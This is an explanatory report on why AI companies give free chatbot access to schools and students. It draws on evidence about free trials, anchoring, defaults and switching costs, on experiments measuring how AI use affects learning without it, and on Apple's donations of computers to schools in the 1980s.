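Dupas returned to four of the six areas a year later and offered every household another net at $2.30. Of the households whose first offer had been above $0.75, 13.7% bought one, and households first offered a net for $0.75 or less were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy. Under anchoring, a low first price should make households less willing to pay $2.30 later.

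The effect was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. The estimate for households offered a free net was similar, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. However, most households in the cheap group already owned one of the new nets and were deciding whether to buy a second, so it is somewhat surprising that they bought at least as often as households still without one.

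Dupas used a statistical model to separate learning from anchoring. In the model, a year's experience raised demand as much as a 30% price cut would, while the earlier price had almost no effect. The size of the learning effect depends on her assumption that a second net is worth 85% as much as a first, and learning explains much less if the two are worth the same. Households' opinions fit her account fairly well, since 90% of those who had acquired the new net thought it was better than their previous ones.

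Her vouchers may have prevented anchoring by showing the recommended retail price and the size of the discount. Google's student offer also states the later price, but OpenAI has not told teachers what the later price will be. Anchoring could therefore be a bigger problem for the teacher programmes than it was for the nets.

People who try a free product may learn that it isn't worth paying for. Dupas expected a free bottle of water disinfectant to do little for later sales, because a family notices the taste of chlorine at once but can't tell within a month whether its children are ill less often. She also reinterpreted an earlier Kenyan study of deworming pills, in which a small fee reduced take-up from 75% to 19%. Many people had read that as evidence that free treatment makes families unwilling to pay, but Dupas thought the families might have learned from the free pills that the nausea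 outweighed the benefit to their own children. Similarly, a teacher could find that correcting an AI's lesson plans takes longer than writing them herself.

Commercial free trials look less promising than the bed nets. Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied more than 16,000 customers of a European digital television company, some of whom had joined through a free trial. The free-trial customers watched less and left sooner than those who had paid from the start. NZ Herald reported that they stayed only a third as long. Over the whole time they stayed, they were worth 59% less to the company.

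The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different people. Dupas counted purchases among all the households that got an offer, including those that turned the first one down, while Datta and colleagues compared people who had already become customers. Suppose that 10 of 100 households would buy a television service at full price, and that eight of them would still have it a year later. If a free trial led 40 households to sign up and 14 of them to stay, the share who stay would fall from 80% to 35%, but the company would end up with six more customers.

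The television customers weren't randomly assigned to a free trial, and people who wait for one may care less about television to begin with. Datta and colleagues tried to correct for this selection effect by modelling who took the trial and matching similar customers, but these methods can miss differences that a company's records don't contain. Regular customers also had 12-month contracts with a penalty for leaving early, so some could have stayed because of the contract rather than because they had joined without a trial.

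Trial customers gave more weight to how much they used the service when deciding whether to keep it. They also responded more to advertising and direct marketing. Companies that give away AI accounts therefore have a reason to keep prompting people to use them. Foubert, one of the three researchers, has separately advised companies to wait until a service works well before offering trials, since a bad first experience can lose a customer who might have joined later.

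### Liking Bing or forgetting to leave it

The best evidence on inattention comes from web search, where two free products compete and almost everyone uses the same one. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to record the searches of 1,461 American computer users for two months. The participants were recruited from an online survey panel in spring 2024, and 96% of them had been using Google.

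Researchers asked some of the Google users which search engine they wanted and showed them how to change the setting. Only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing, about two people in a group of 149. Most Google users evidently preferred Google or believed they did.

The researchers offered other Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again and reminded them how to switch back. When offered $10, 58% accepted, and 33% of those who switched then chose to stay with Bing. In the exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. They could tick both answers, so these results also don't separate learning from habit.

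A third group was offered $10 to use Bing for only two days, and 81% accepted. They heard nothing more about it. Bing still had 66% of their searches after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked them why they were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Two days of Bing without a reminder thus had a larger lasting effect than two weeks with one. Among people who accepted the money and met its conditions, Bing's share at the end was 46% without the reminder and 35% with it. The two-day offer probably also attracted people more attached to Google, since it required less of them. Those people should have been quicker to switch back, so inattention may account for more than the 11-point gap. Allcott and colleagues estimated that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine, and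 that the effort of switching has little effect on those who do.

Trying the other search engine helped only Bing. When Bing users had to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google, and the share was no higher among those who had been paid to use Google for two weeks. Each of these groups had only about 30 people, but the result makes sense because nearly all Bing users must already have known Google. Google users, however, underestimated Bing. Before trying it, they expected its links to be almost as irrelevant as Bing's real results listed in reverse order.

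Allcott and colleagues know that their volunteers were younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who fill in surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow had consulted for Google in litigation. Both search engines stayed free, so the experiment can't show whether people who liked Bing would have paid for it.

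### Which experiment a school account resembles

A university that emails its students a free ChatGPT Edu login is doing roughly what Chen and Yang did for the students who received only the tool. Many students will activate the account because they want a chatbot anyway, then carry on as before. For them, the free account mainly saves money. It might have a larger effect on a teacher who has never tried a chatbot, but she is also the most likely to ignore the email.

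The AI coursework that OpenAI recommends to colleges is closer to the quizzes, and a graded assignment is a stronger incentive than $2.50. A statistics course that has students analyse a dataset with ChatGPT could show them a use they would not have looked for, and they might keep using it that way after the course. Training can resemble either stage of the Beijing encouragement. A talk about what Claude can do is much like the newsletters, which had no visible effect, but a workshop where teachers build their own classroom tools with Claude requires them to use it.

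The comparison is limited because the Beijing students could skip a quiz and lose only the chance at a prize. Students can't skip an assignment so easily, and people who resent having to use something may drop it as soon as they can. The quizzes also led students to news they came to value, whereas a dull compulsory exercise with a chatbot might only convince students that chatbots are dull.

Telling users that a free period is ending could matter as much as their use of the product during it. If OpenAI gives schools the notice it has promised, teachers will be like the Bing users who had to choose again, and those who stay will mostly be people who found the product useful or had got used to it. A student whose Google plan renews without a reminder is more like the people the researchers paid for two days and then left alone, except that forgetting to cancel costs her money.

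A university can also make one chatbot the obvious choice by supplying it to everyone. Allcott and colleagues simulated similar defaults for search engines. If every browser started with Bing, Bing's market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many would stay with an engine they liked less. If browsers started with Bing and later asked users to choose, Google would lose 15 percentage points of market share and users would be about as well off as before. A university could copy the second arrangement by supplying one chatbot for a year and then asking students which they want. This would work best with a product that students don't already know.

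### The first free years run out in India

India is a large test of what people do when free AI plans end. On November 4, 2025, OpenAI began giving users there a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-priced subscription. After the free year, OpenAI charges ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). The first subscribers had until November 2026 to cancel or start paying.

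OpenAI can count how many of these subscribers let the payment go through, but a high figure for November would be a poor measure of how many wanted the plan. Some will have meant to cancel. Others may not notice the charge for a month or two, and by early December even the earliest subscribers had only just reached their second payment. Renewals in the spring will be more informative, since among people who were not reminded, the number using Bing was still falling weeks after their two days ended. Press coverage will have reduced this inattention somewhat. Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), published the day before the first free years ended, told readers how to find their own date and stop the charge.

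A cancellation is also ambiguous, because someone who refuses to pay ₹399 can go on using the free version of ChatGPT every day. OpenAI may still earn money from her, since it announced in August that it would show advertisements in India to users of both the free version and Go, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). With advertisements, a subscriber who starts paying may get a less pleasant product than the one she tried for most of her free year.

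OpenAI seems to expect some resistance to the full price. Kanchwala reported in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 each, about a quarter of the normal ₹399. The offer could appear after a user gave price as the reason for leaving and named Gemini as the alternative. The television company's trial customers responded well to this kind of marketing. The discount may be a response to anchoring, but ₹399 may also be more than some people can afford, whether or not they ever had the plan free.

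OpenAI could test these explanations separately fairly easily. If it reminded a random half of subscribers a week before the first charge, the difference in renewals between the two halves would measure the effect of inattention. To test for anchoring, it would need to offer Go at the same ₹399 to similar people who had never had a free year.

Evidence from Google's current offer to American students will take longer to arrive, because their free years don't end until 2027. These students will also be hard to compare with those on OpenAI's shorter offer, because the plans differ in price and in how much a student loses by cancelling.

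### Using more than one chatbot

Renewal figures from one company also miss people who keep its product and add another. This is rare in search. Before the Bing experiment began, the Google users made about 98% of their searches on Google, although Bing was free and easy to reach. Allcott and colleagues had selected people with one regular search engine, so the figure for all users is probably somewhat lower, but it still shows that people rarely use an easy alternative when they see no reason to try it.

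Chatbot users may have more reason than search users to try a rival product, because two chatbots can give noticeably different answers to the same request. Companies are also giving away rival products at the same time. Indians, for example, could get free subscriptions to ChatGPT Go, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. Most of the Google users who stayed with Bing had discovered that it was better than they thought, and someone with three free subscriptions can find out how good each one is before paying for any. Overlapping offers should therefore weaken the advantage that any one company gets from its own offer.

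A student could still keep using the chatbot she opened first out of inattention. To find out, researchers would need to record which chatbots people send their questions to, as the browser extension did for searches. A survey that asks only which chatbots people have used would not show that a student who has used three sends 95% of her questions to one.

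## How using AI affects the ability to work without it

Researchers have to take a chatbot away and test what people can do alone to learn whether they depend on it. Records of which chatbots people use aren't enough to tell, because someone who uses one heavily may still be able to manage without it.

### Measuring skill dependence

Nobody can observe how well an AI user would work alone if she had never had AI, so researchers measure dependence in a skill by comparing similar groups:

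skill dependence = unaided score of people who never had AI − unaided score of similar people who used it

Suppose two similar classes both average 40 out of 100 on an essay test in September. In June, when neither may use AI, the class that has had a chatbot all year averages 55 and the other averages 65. The first class would probably have scored 10 points higher without the chatbot, but a teacher who compared only its September and June scores would see just a 15-point gain. If it had averaged 70, the chatbot would have made its pupils better at working without AI, however often they used it.

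Depending on a tool can be worthwhile even when it weakens a skill. Accountants who grew up with spreadsheets are probably worse than their predecessors at adding long columns by hand, but this matters to few of their clients.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that AI companies' usage records don't settle how AI affects the ability to work without it, because they show what people, often already skilled, produce with AI and not what learners can later do without it. Fan argues that a proper test should take place after a delay and include unfamiliar problems, but few experiments so far do both.

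### How a task can go by without practice

A student who writes an essay on carbon capture by herself has to recall what she read, choose a claim, notice that her third paragraph contradicts her first, and fix it. This is tiring, but she learns much of what she does through that effort. Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice feel harder but learning last longer.

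If a student asks a chatbot to write her essay, she doesn't practice recalling the material or correcting her own mistakes. The essay is good, so neither she nor her teacher notices what she hasn't learned. The next assignment builds on this one, so she may find it harder than her classmates do, which gives her more reason to ask the chatbot again.

A tutor that withholds answers is meant to interrupt this sequence early. It might ask which cost matters most and leave the rest to her, so she still has to attempt the step and can get it wrong. She may avoid that work by asking for repeated hints until little is left to figure out. A tutor can also withhold too much. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, in which those who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect.

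Another approach is to give full help, but later. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested this in a laboratory study of 105 students doing a reading task. Students who could open a chatbot only when software allowed it did better on a later test than those who could use it throughout. The approach is based on *productive failure*, the idea that a failed attempt can prepare a student to understand the explanation that follows.

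### Turkish pupils with and without a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. They came from about 50 classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

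Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used the same model with instructions, including input from teachers, to guide them with hints instead of solutions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the rest had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

During practice, the plain chatbot raised marks by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. If pupils without AI averaged 60 out of 100, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. Pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those without AI.

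The guided tutor therefore prevented most of the harm. It more than doubled pupils' practice marks but didn't make them measurably better at mathematics. A school that judged either product by pupils' homework would have greatly overestimated how much they learned from it.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might teach better or do more of the user's work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments using the later GPT-5 with 1,222 American adults. In the first two experiments, participants solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had each solution and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave participants three more problems.

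In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while similar people stayed in the AI group because the chatbot helped them. The second experiment corrected this by using a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

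The 6-point gap probably reflects missed practice more than a loss of existing skills, since the group without AI had just worked through 11 problems. Participants who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored it solved 89%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and people who find fractions easy need less help.

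Model quality seems to have mattered little in earlier studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the better model. This finding may not hold for today's models, which can complete whole projects.

### Learning to program with AI

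In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

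Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
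| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two highest scorers also had AI write code but then asked how it worked, so having AI write code did not by itself prevent learning.

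These groups are tiny, and the developers sorted themselves into them, so someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have done well under any conditions. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted through a week of using Trio at work.

The pilot studies showed how hard it can be to find people who will work without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked participants' screen recordings.

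### When AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that using an ordinary chatbot could improve how well students later performed without it. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others.

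A week later, students who had been allowed AI still led by 3.9 percentage points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. This result is less certain than the first, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but some students had on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it roughly halves the initial gain.

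Most of the AI users asked for explanations, and only 9% used AI purely to do the work for them. That group wrote much better essays with AI, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple model. A chatbot that explains things makes each minute of reading more productive. If the chatbot writes the essay, the student's effort no longer improves what she hands in, so she has less reason to try.

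The time limit may explain much of why these results are more favourable than some others. Both groups spent almost all of the 35 minutes working, and the AI users shifted some of that time from writing to reading. At home, a student can finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

They also calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, although many of those tested specially designed tutors. In an early example from autumn 2023, Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with a purpose-built AI tutor as in their usual class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*.

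Other trials found no difference. In one with 117 participants, cited by Fan but run by a different Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on knowledge or the ability to apply it. Guided tutors don't always do better than plain chatbots. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that pushed learners to use the same AI more actively, and later test scores rose in four of them. In one of the other two, by Bassner and colleagues, students learned about as much from a guided tutor as from ChatGPT. In the other, by Franco and colleagues, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

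### A semester in Chile and 30 months in China

A free account lasts much longer than a laboratory session. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials run during one semester with about 300 econometrics students in Chile. All the students could use a course assistant that Gallegos had built inside ChatGPT.

Before the midterm, a random third of the class received three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, but exam results did not change. Before the final, a random half of the class received advice on how to use the assistant as a tutor, with prompts for practice questions and a reminder to check its answers. Their exam results rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and their chance of passing rose by 12 percentage points.

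Gallegos could not compare using AI with not using it, because the university's rules did not let him withhold the assistant. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a longer trial in Taiwan, in which high-school students took a Python course that ended with an exam without devices. That trial did not make the comparison either, because both groups had the same AI tutor and differed only in how the system chose their practice problems.

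*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the longest comparison between users and non-users. It followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months, but was not randomised. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores fell by 18% on the high-school entrance exam and by 24% on the college entrance exam. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a test after one week would miss much of it.

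Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how scores changed among new users and among pupils who had not started, over the same months. This accounts for lasting differences between pupils, but not for problems that arise around the time a pupil starts using AI. For example, a boy who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot to get through his homework, but his exam scores would have fallen even without it.

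Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it, presumably because AI was doing the work. Users who spent about as long on homework as other pupils lost little. This fits the Middlebury result, where students could not save time by using AI. It also suggests that schools should pay more attention to how long homework takes than to whether pupils used a chatbot.

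Fan describes similar evidence from the United States, in a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. They did worse on later supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. FutureEd, an education think tank, quotes Rismanchian's worry that this "cognitive surrender" extends to writing and science.

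The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* contrasts the Chinese pupils' unguided use of AI with the AI tools that the Bank's own teams carefully design and evaluate. Students using Google's free year of Gemini are closer to the Chinese pupils' situation, unless their teachers guide them.

The largest free programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic are for teachers, but researchers have barely tested how using AI affects teachers' own skills. FutureEd describes an experiment in Turkey in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks teachers may have used AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the material was not good enough. This concern is about teaching with AI, and researchers would have to test these teachers without it to find out whether they had become worse at planning lessons alone.

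### What students say about their reliance

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 postgraduate computer science students at the University of Hertfordshire in England for *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education*. About 70% called AI tools at least moderately essential to their academic success (30.1% chose "moderately", 28.0% "very" and 11.7% "absolutely").

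But only 6.7% used AI for their studies every day, and 56% used it less than once a week, so at least a quarter of the students must have called it essential while using it less than weekly. They may want it for a few difficult assignments, or believe that their classmates gain an advantage from it. Neither reason would show that they had become less able to work without AI.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of reliance. *Cognitive reliance* means using AI for mental work such as organising ideas, solving problems or checking an answer. *Early reliance* means turning to AI before thinking independently, searching or asking an instructor. A student who writes a proof and then has Claude look for gaps shows cognitive reliance but not early reliance.

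A survey covered 118 students in AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Students with more cognitive reliance reported more positive effects, such as saving time and improving their work. Those with more early reliance reported greater academic benefits but also more harm, including lower motivation and weaker critical thinking. This fits the idea of productive failure, but the survey can't show whether the early reliance or the harm came first, because students who are already struggling may turn to AI sooner. A grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the research.

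Students are also poor judges of how much AI affects their learning. In the Middlebury experiment, those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain. Those who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured gain.

### Needing AI and needing a particular company

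Suppose a student can no longer write a decent report by herself, and OpenAI ends her free access to ChatGPT. If Claude and Gemini write equally good reports for the same price, she can use one of them instead. Her lost skill gives her a reason to pay for some AI, but not for ChatGPT in particular.

The Chinese pupils used chatbots from several competing companies. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* lists the most popular as Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen. The study links lower exam scores to using AI, whichever company supplied it. The Hertfordshire students also used several companies' products, most often ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

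At Rensselaer, students who relied more on AI seemed less attached to a single supplier. Students who used several AI tools reported more reliance of both kinds than those who used only one, and less confidence in working without AI. The students who would have the most trouble without AI may therefore be among the best prepared to replace any one chatbot.

Skill loss becomes dependence on one company when the student has no good substitute for its product. Her university might allow only one chatbot for coursework, or she might only be able to afford a free one. One company's model might also be much better at the work she can no longer do herself. What she has learned could also be specific to one product. Teachers in Anthropic's programme with Teach For All learn to build classroom tools with Claude, and some of that knowledge may be of little use with other products. If all the companies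 raised their prices together, switching wouldn't help her, and she would depend on the industry as a whole.

A company that weakens its users' skills therefore creates customers for its competitors as well. It benefits most commercially if it already has most of the market or supplies the only chatbot a school permits.

Researchers could measure the two kinds of dependence separately by taking away only the usual chatbot from some students and every chatbot from others, then giving both groups the same assignment. The experiments on learning have taken away all AI, so they don't measure how much worse a student would do if she lost only her usual chatbot.

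## Donated school technology and the cost of switching

A student can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a school would need longer to change supplier because it also has to move files and accounts and retrain staff. Schools have accepted free and discounted computers since the early 1980s, and what they did afterwards gives some idea of how long they stay with a supplier.

### Low prices first, high prices later

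Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain why a company might sell below cost to someone who will later find it hard to leave. Their survey draws on models that Klemperer began publishing in the 1980s. The simplest has two equally good companies and a customer who buys in two periods. Neither company can promise in advance what it will charge later, and competition leads to these prices:

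first price = first-period cost − switching cost

second price = second-period cost + switching cost

Suppose two companies each spend $20 a year to supply a teacher with a chatbot, and switching between them would take $20 worth of her time. In the second year, the company she already uses can charge her just under $40, because its rival must charge at least $20 to avoid a loss and she would also lose $20 worth of time by switching. Both companies know this, so they compete for her by cutting the first year's price to zero. She pays about $40 over the two years, the same as if switching took no time.

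Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs", though the customer in the example is no worse off overall. They do not consider the low first price predatory.

Real companies lose many of their free users and have to wait for the money from the rest. Let c be the cost of supplying one free user, r the share of free users who stay, and s the switching cost. The discount factor, d, is what a dollar received later is worth today. The offer breaks even when

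c = d × r × s

Suppose a free account costs the company $20 (c), 30% of teachers stay when they have to pay (r), and a dollar earned later is worth 90 cents at the start (d). The switching cost must then be about $74 for the company to break even. If it gives accounts to 1,000 teachers, it spends $20,000. The 300 who stay each pay $74 more than their accounts cost to run, which brings in $22,200, worth about $20,000 at the start. The break-even switching cost would be $37 if 60% of the teachers stayed and $222 if only 10% did.

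Switching could easily cost a school $74 per teacher. If an hour of a teacher's time costs the district $40, two hours of retraining would cost $80. The switching cost is probably far lower for a student who asks a chatbot occasional questions.

The formula assumes that the company can charge everyone who stays the full switching cost, and that the higher price doesn't change how many stay. In practice, some users would leave over a much smaller increase. The switching cost also limits the total extra the company can charge a user, however long they stay. If a rival keeps selling at cost, a teacher who would lose $74 by switching should accept about $15 extra a year for five years, but not $74 extra every year.

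The formula also leaves out some of the company's gains and losses. A free account costs the company more if the user would otherwise have paid for it, and less if she provides useful feedback or sees advertisements. A user who strongly prefers the brand may also pay extra for it even when switching would cost her nothing.

Competition for new users reduces the profit. If the switching cost is $100, each free user is worth $27 to the company, $7 more than the company spends on her. A rival could then offer the free account plus $5 worth of training and still make $2, and companies would keep raising their offers until the $7 was gone. High switching costs can therefore lead to generous gifts without making the companies especially profitable.

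A rival can also offer its product free to people who already use something else. If the rival in the $74 example gives the teacher a free second year instead of charging her $20, her current supplier can charge at most $74 in total, which is $54 above its cost. Each free user is then worth less than $15, and the original offer loses money. If either OpenAI or Anthropic extends its free period for teachers again, the other may find it hard to start charging.

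The person who gets the bargain may not be the one who pays later. For example, a teacher can choose a free chatbot in 2026, and her district may have to pay for it in 2028. Farrell and Klemperer also think the simplest model is too optimistic even when the same customer buys both times, because people use too much of a product while it is artificially cheap and too little once it is expensive. They judge that switching costs are, on balance, more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

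Researchers have modelled switching costs more often than they have measured them. In one study that Farrell and Klemperer describe, Greenstein found that US federal agencies buying large computers in the 1970s tended to choose their existing supplier, even after he accounted for other reasons why the agency and supplier might suit each other. In another, Shum estimated that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals. Changing cereal requires no retraining, so estimates of this kind evidently include a lot of habit and brand preference.

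### What a school has to replace

A school's switching costs come from several things it has built up around a product:

| What the school has | What it must do to leave | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Export and convert them, then repair shared links | Technical staff and teachers |
| Accounts | Set up new logins for staff and pupils | Technical staff |
| Teacher training | Teach staff to use the new product | Teachers |
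| Lesson materials | Rewrite whatever depends on the old product | Teachers |
| Device management | Set up the laptops again, or replace them | Technical staff |
| Linked software | Reconnect registers, gradebooks and other services | Technical staff |

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional ones. A teacher who has learned to use both Claude and ChatGPT can switch between them without relearning either, but a school that moves its files from one company to another has to repeat the work if it moves back. Free access to several chatbots should therefore reduce learning costs, but it does little to make a district's files and logins easier to move.

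Much of the cost of switching never appears in a budget. A district that asks 500 teachers to spend six hours each adapting their lessons uses 3,000 hours of their time, worth $120,000 at $40 an hour. An administrator who compares only subscription prices could therefore change supplier too readily, while one who has to deal with complaints from 500 teachers might not change at all.

### Apple's gift to California

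Apple was selling computers to schools well before it gave any to California. In 1978 it became the main supplier of small computers to the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (MECC), a state-backed organization that provided computing to schools. According to *An Apple (II) for Teacher* (2026), a history of Apple's school business, MECC had sold about 10,000 Apples to Minnesota schools by the end of 1984. MECC also produced unusually good teaching software. It gave the programs away at first and later let schools copy them without limit for a flat fee, but schools needed an Apple II to run most of them.

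Apple co-founder Steve Jobs thought schools were buying computers too slowly. He wanted to give one to every school in the United States and lobbied Congress for a tax deduction that would make this affordable. The House passed the bill 323 to 62, but the Senate never voted on it (Hack Education, 2015). In September 1982, California approved a similar scheme, which for 18 months let companies subtract 25% of the market value of computers they gave to schools from their state tax bills.

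Apple offered an Apple IIe, a monitor, a disk drive and the programming language Logo to about 9,250 California schools. *9,250 Apples for the teacher* (Uston, 1983) reports that the packages had a retail value of more than $21 million, but that Apple expected to spend only about $5.2 million on them and to get $4 million back in tax credits. The net cost was therefore about $1 million, or little more than $100 per school.

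If Apple made $500 on each additional computer, it could have recovered that cost by selling about 2,000 more, or roughly one for every four or five schools. One computer is too few for a class, so a school that liked its first one had a reason to buy more of the same kind.

Some of Apple's dealers expected the gift to bring in business. Apple promised dealers a free computer for every 50 schools whose staff they introduced to the machine, and 85% of the roughly 170 dealers in the state took part. One in San Francisco told Uston that acquainting people with the equipment was "bound to increase sales". Another mentioned an obligation to the community and said he also wanted the publicity.

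Rivals also used the tax credit, but on a smaller scale. Education Week's *Computers Column* (1985) counted 9,000 donated Apples in California, against 640 machines from Hewlett-Packard, 450 from Kaypro, 420 from IBM, 320 from Commodore and 54 from Atari. Apple had supplied about 83% of the total. Hewlett-Packard began by equipping a whole classroom in each of 14 high schools, which was probably more useful to the pupils there but introduced far fewer schools to the brand.

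By 1984, Apple had about half of the US school market, followed by Radio Shack with 20% and Commodore with 15%. According to *An Apple (II) for Teacher*, schools stayed with Apple because they had teachers who knew the machines, staff who could repair them and large collections of software that ran only on Apples. Most of these switching costs grew with each further purchase.

It is hard to tell how much the California gift contributed to this. Apple led nationally, although only one state had received the computers, and it already had the advantage of MECC's software before the gift began. Neither Apple nor state officials knew how many computers California's schools already owned, so nobody could measure the change properly. The training that came with the gift was also thin. One Los Angeles dealer gave about 35 teachers an hour and 20 minutes of training, which is unlikely to have tied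 them firmly to Apple.

Schools with fewer than 100 pupils did not qualify for a free computer, so it might still be possible to test the gift's effect. A researcher with old purchasing records could compare schools that had 90 pupils in 1983 with schools that had 110. The two groups should have been much alike apart from the gift. If the larger schools later bought noticeably more Apples per pupil, the free computer would be the likely cause.

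### How Apple lost its lead

Apple computers remained common in schools long after the Apple II had become outdated. In 1995, 37.5% of the computers in American public schools still belonged to the Apple II line, which dated from 1977, and another 20% were Macintoshes. This looks like strong lock-in, though some schools may have kept their old computers because they couldn't afford new ones of any brand.

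New purchases had moved away from Apple by 2001. Apple had about 23% of the US school market in the second quarter of that year, according to International Data Corporation figures in eWeek's *Microsoft Settles Private Suits*. eWeek's *Critics Hit Microsoft Settlement as Hearing Continues* reported that Apple still claimed half of all the computers in education. Both numbers can be right if the lower one counts new sales, because schools kept their old Apples for years after they had begun to buy other computers.

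Hack Education's explanation is that different people began choosing the computers. Early buyers were often individual teachers who wanted to try new ways of teaching. Once schools had many computers and needed to connect them, technical departments and central offices took over the decision. They wanted cheaper machines and ordinary office software. Retraining and rewriting lessons are mostly work for teachers, so that work probably mattered less in the decision once teachers no longer made it.

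Apple's move from the Apple II to the Macintosh may also have helped its competitors. Much Apple II software did not run on a Macintosh, so a school replacing its old machines needed new software and training even if it stayed with Apple. If switching to a competitor was not much more expensive or difficult, the school had little reason to stay. Farrell and Klemperer mention that switching costs can arise between one company's own products, as they did at IBM before it made its computers compatible with one another.

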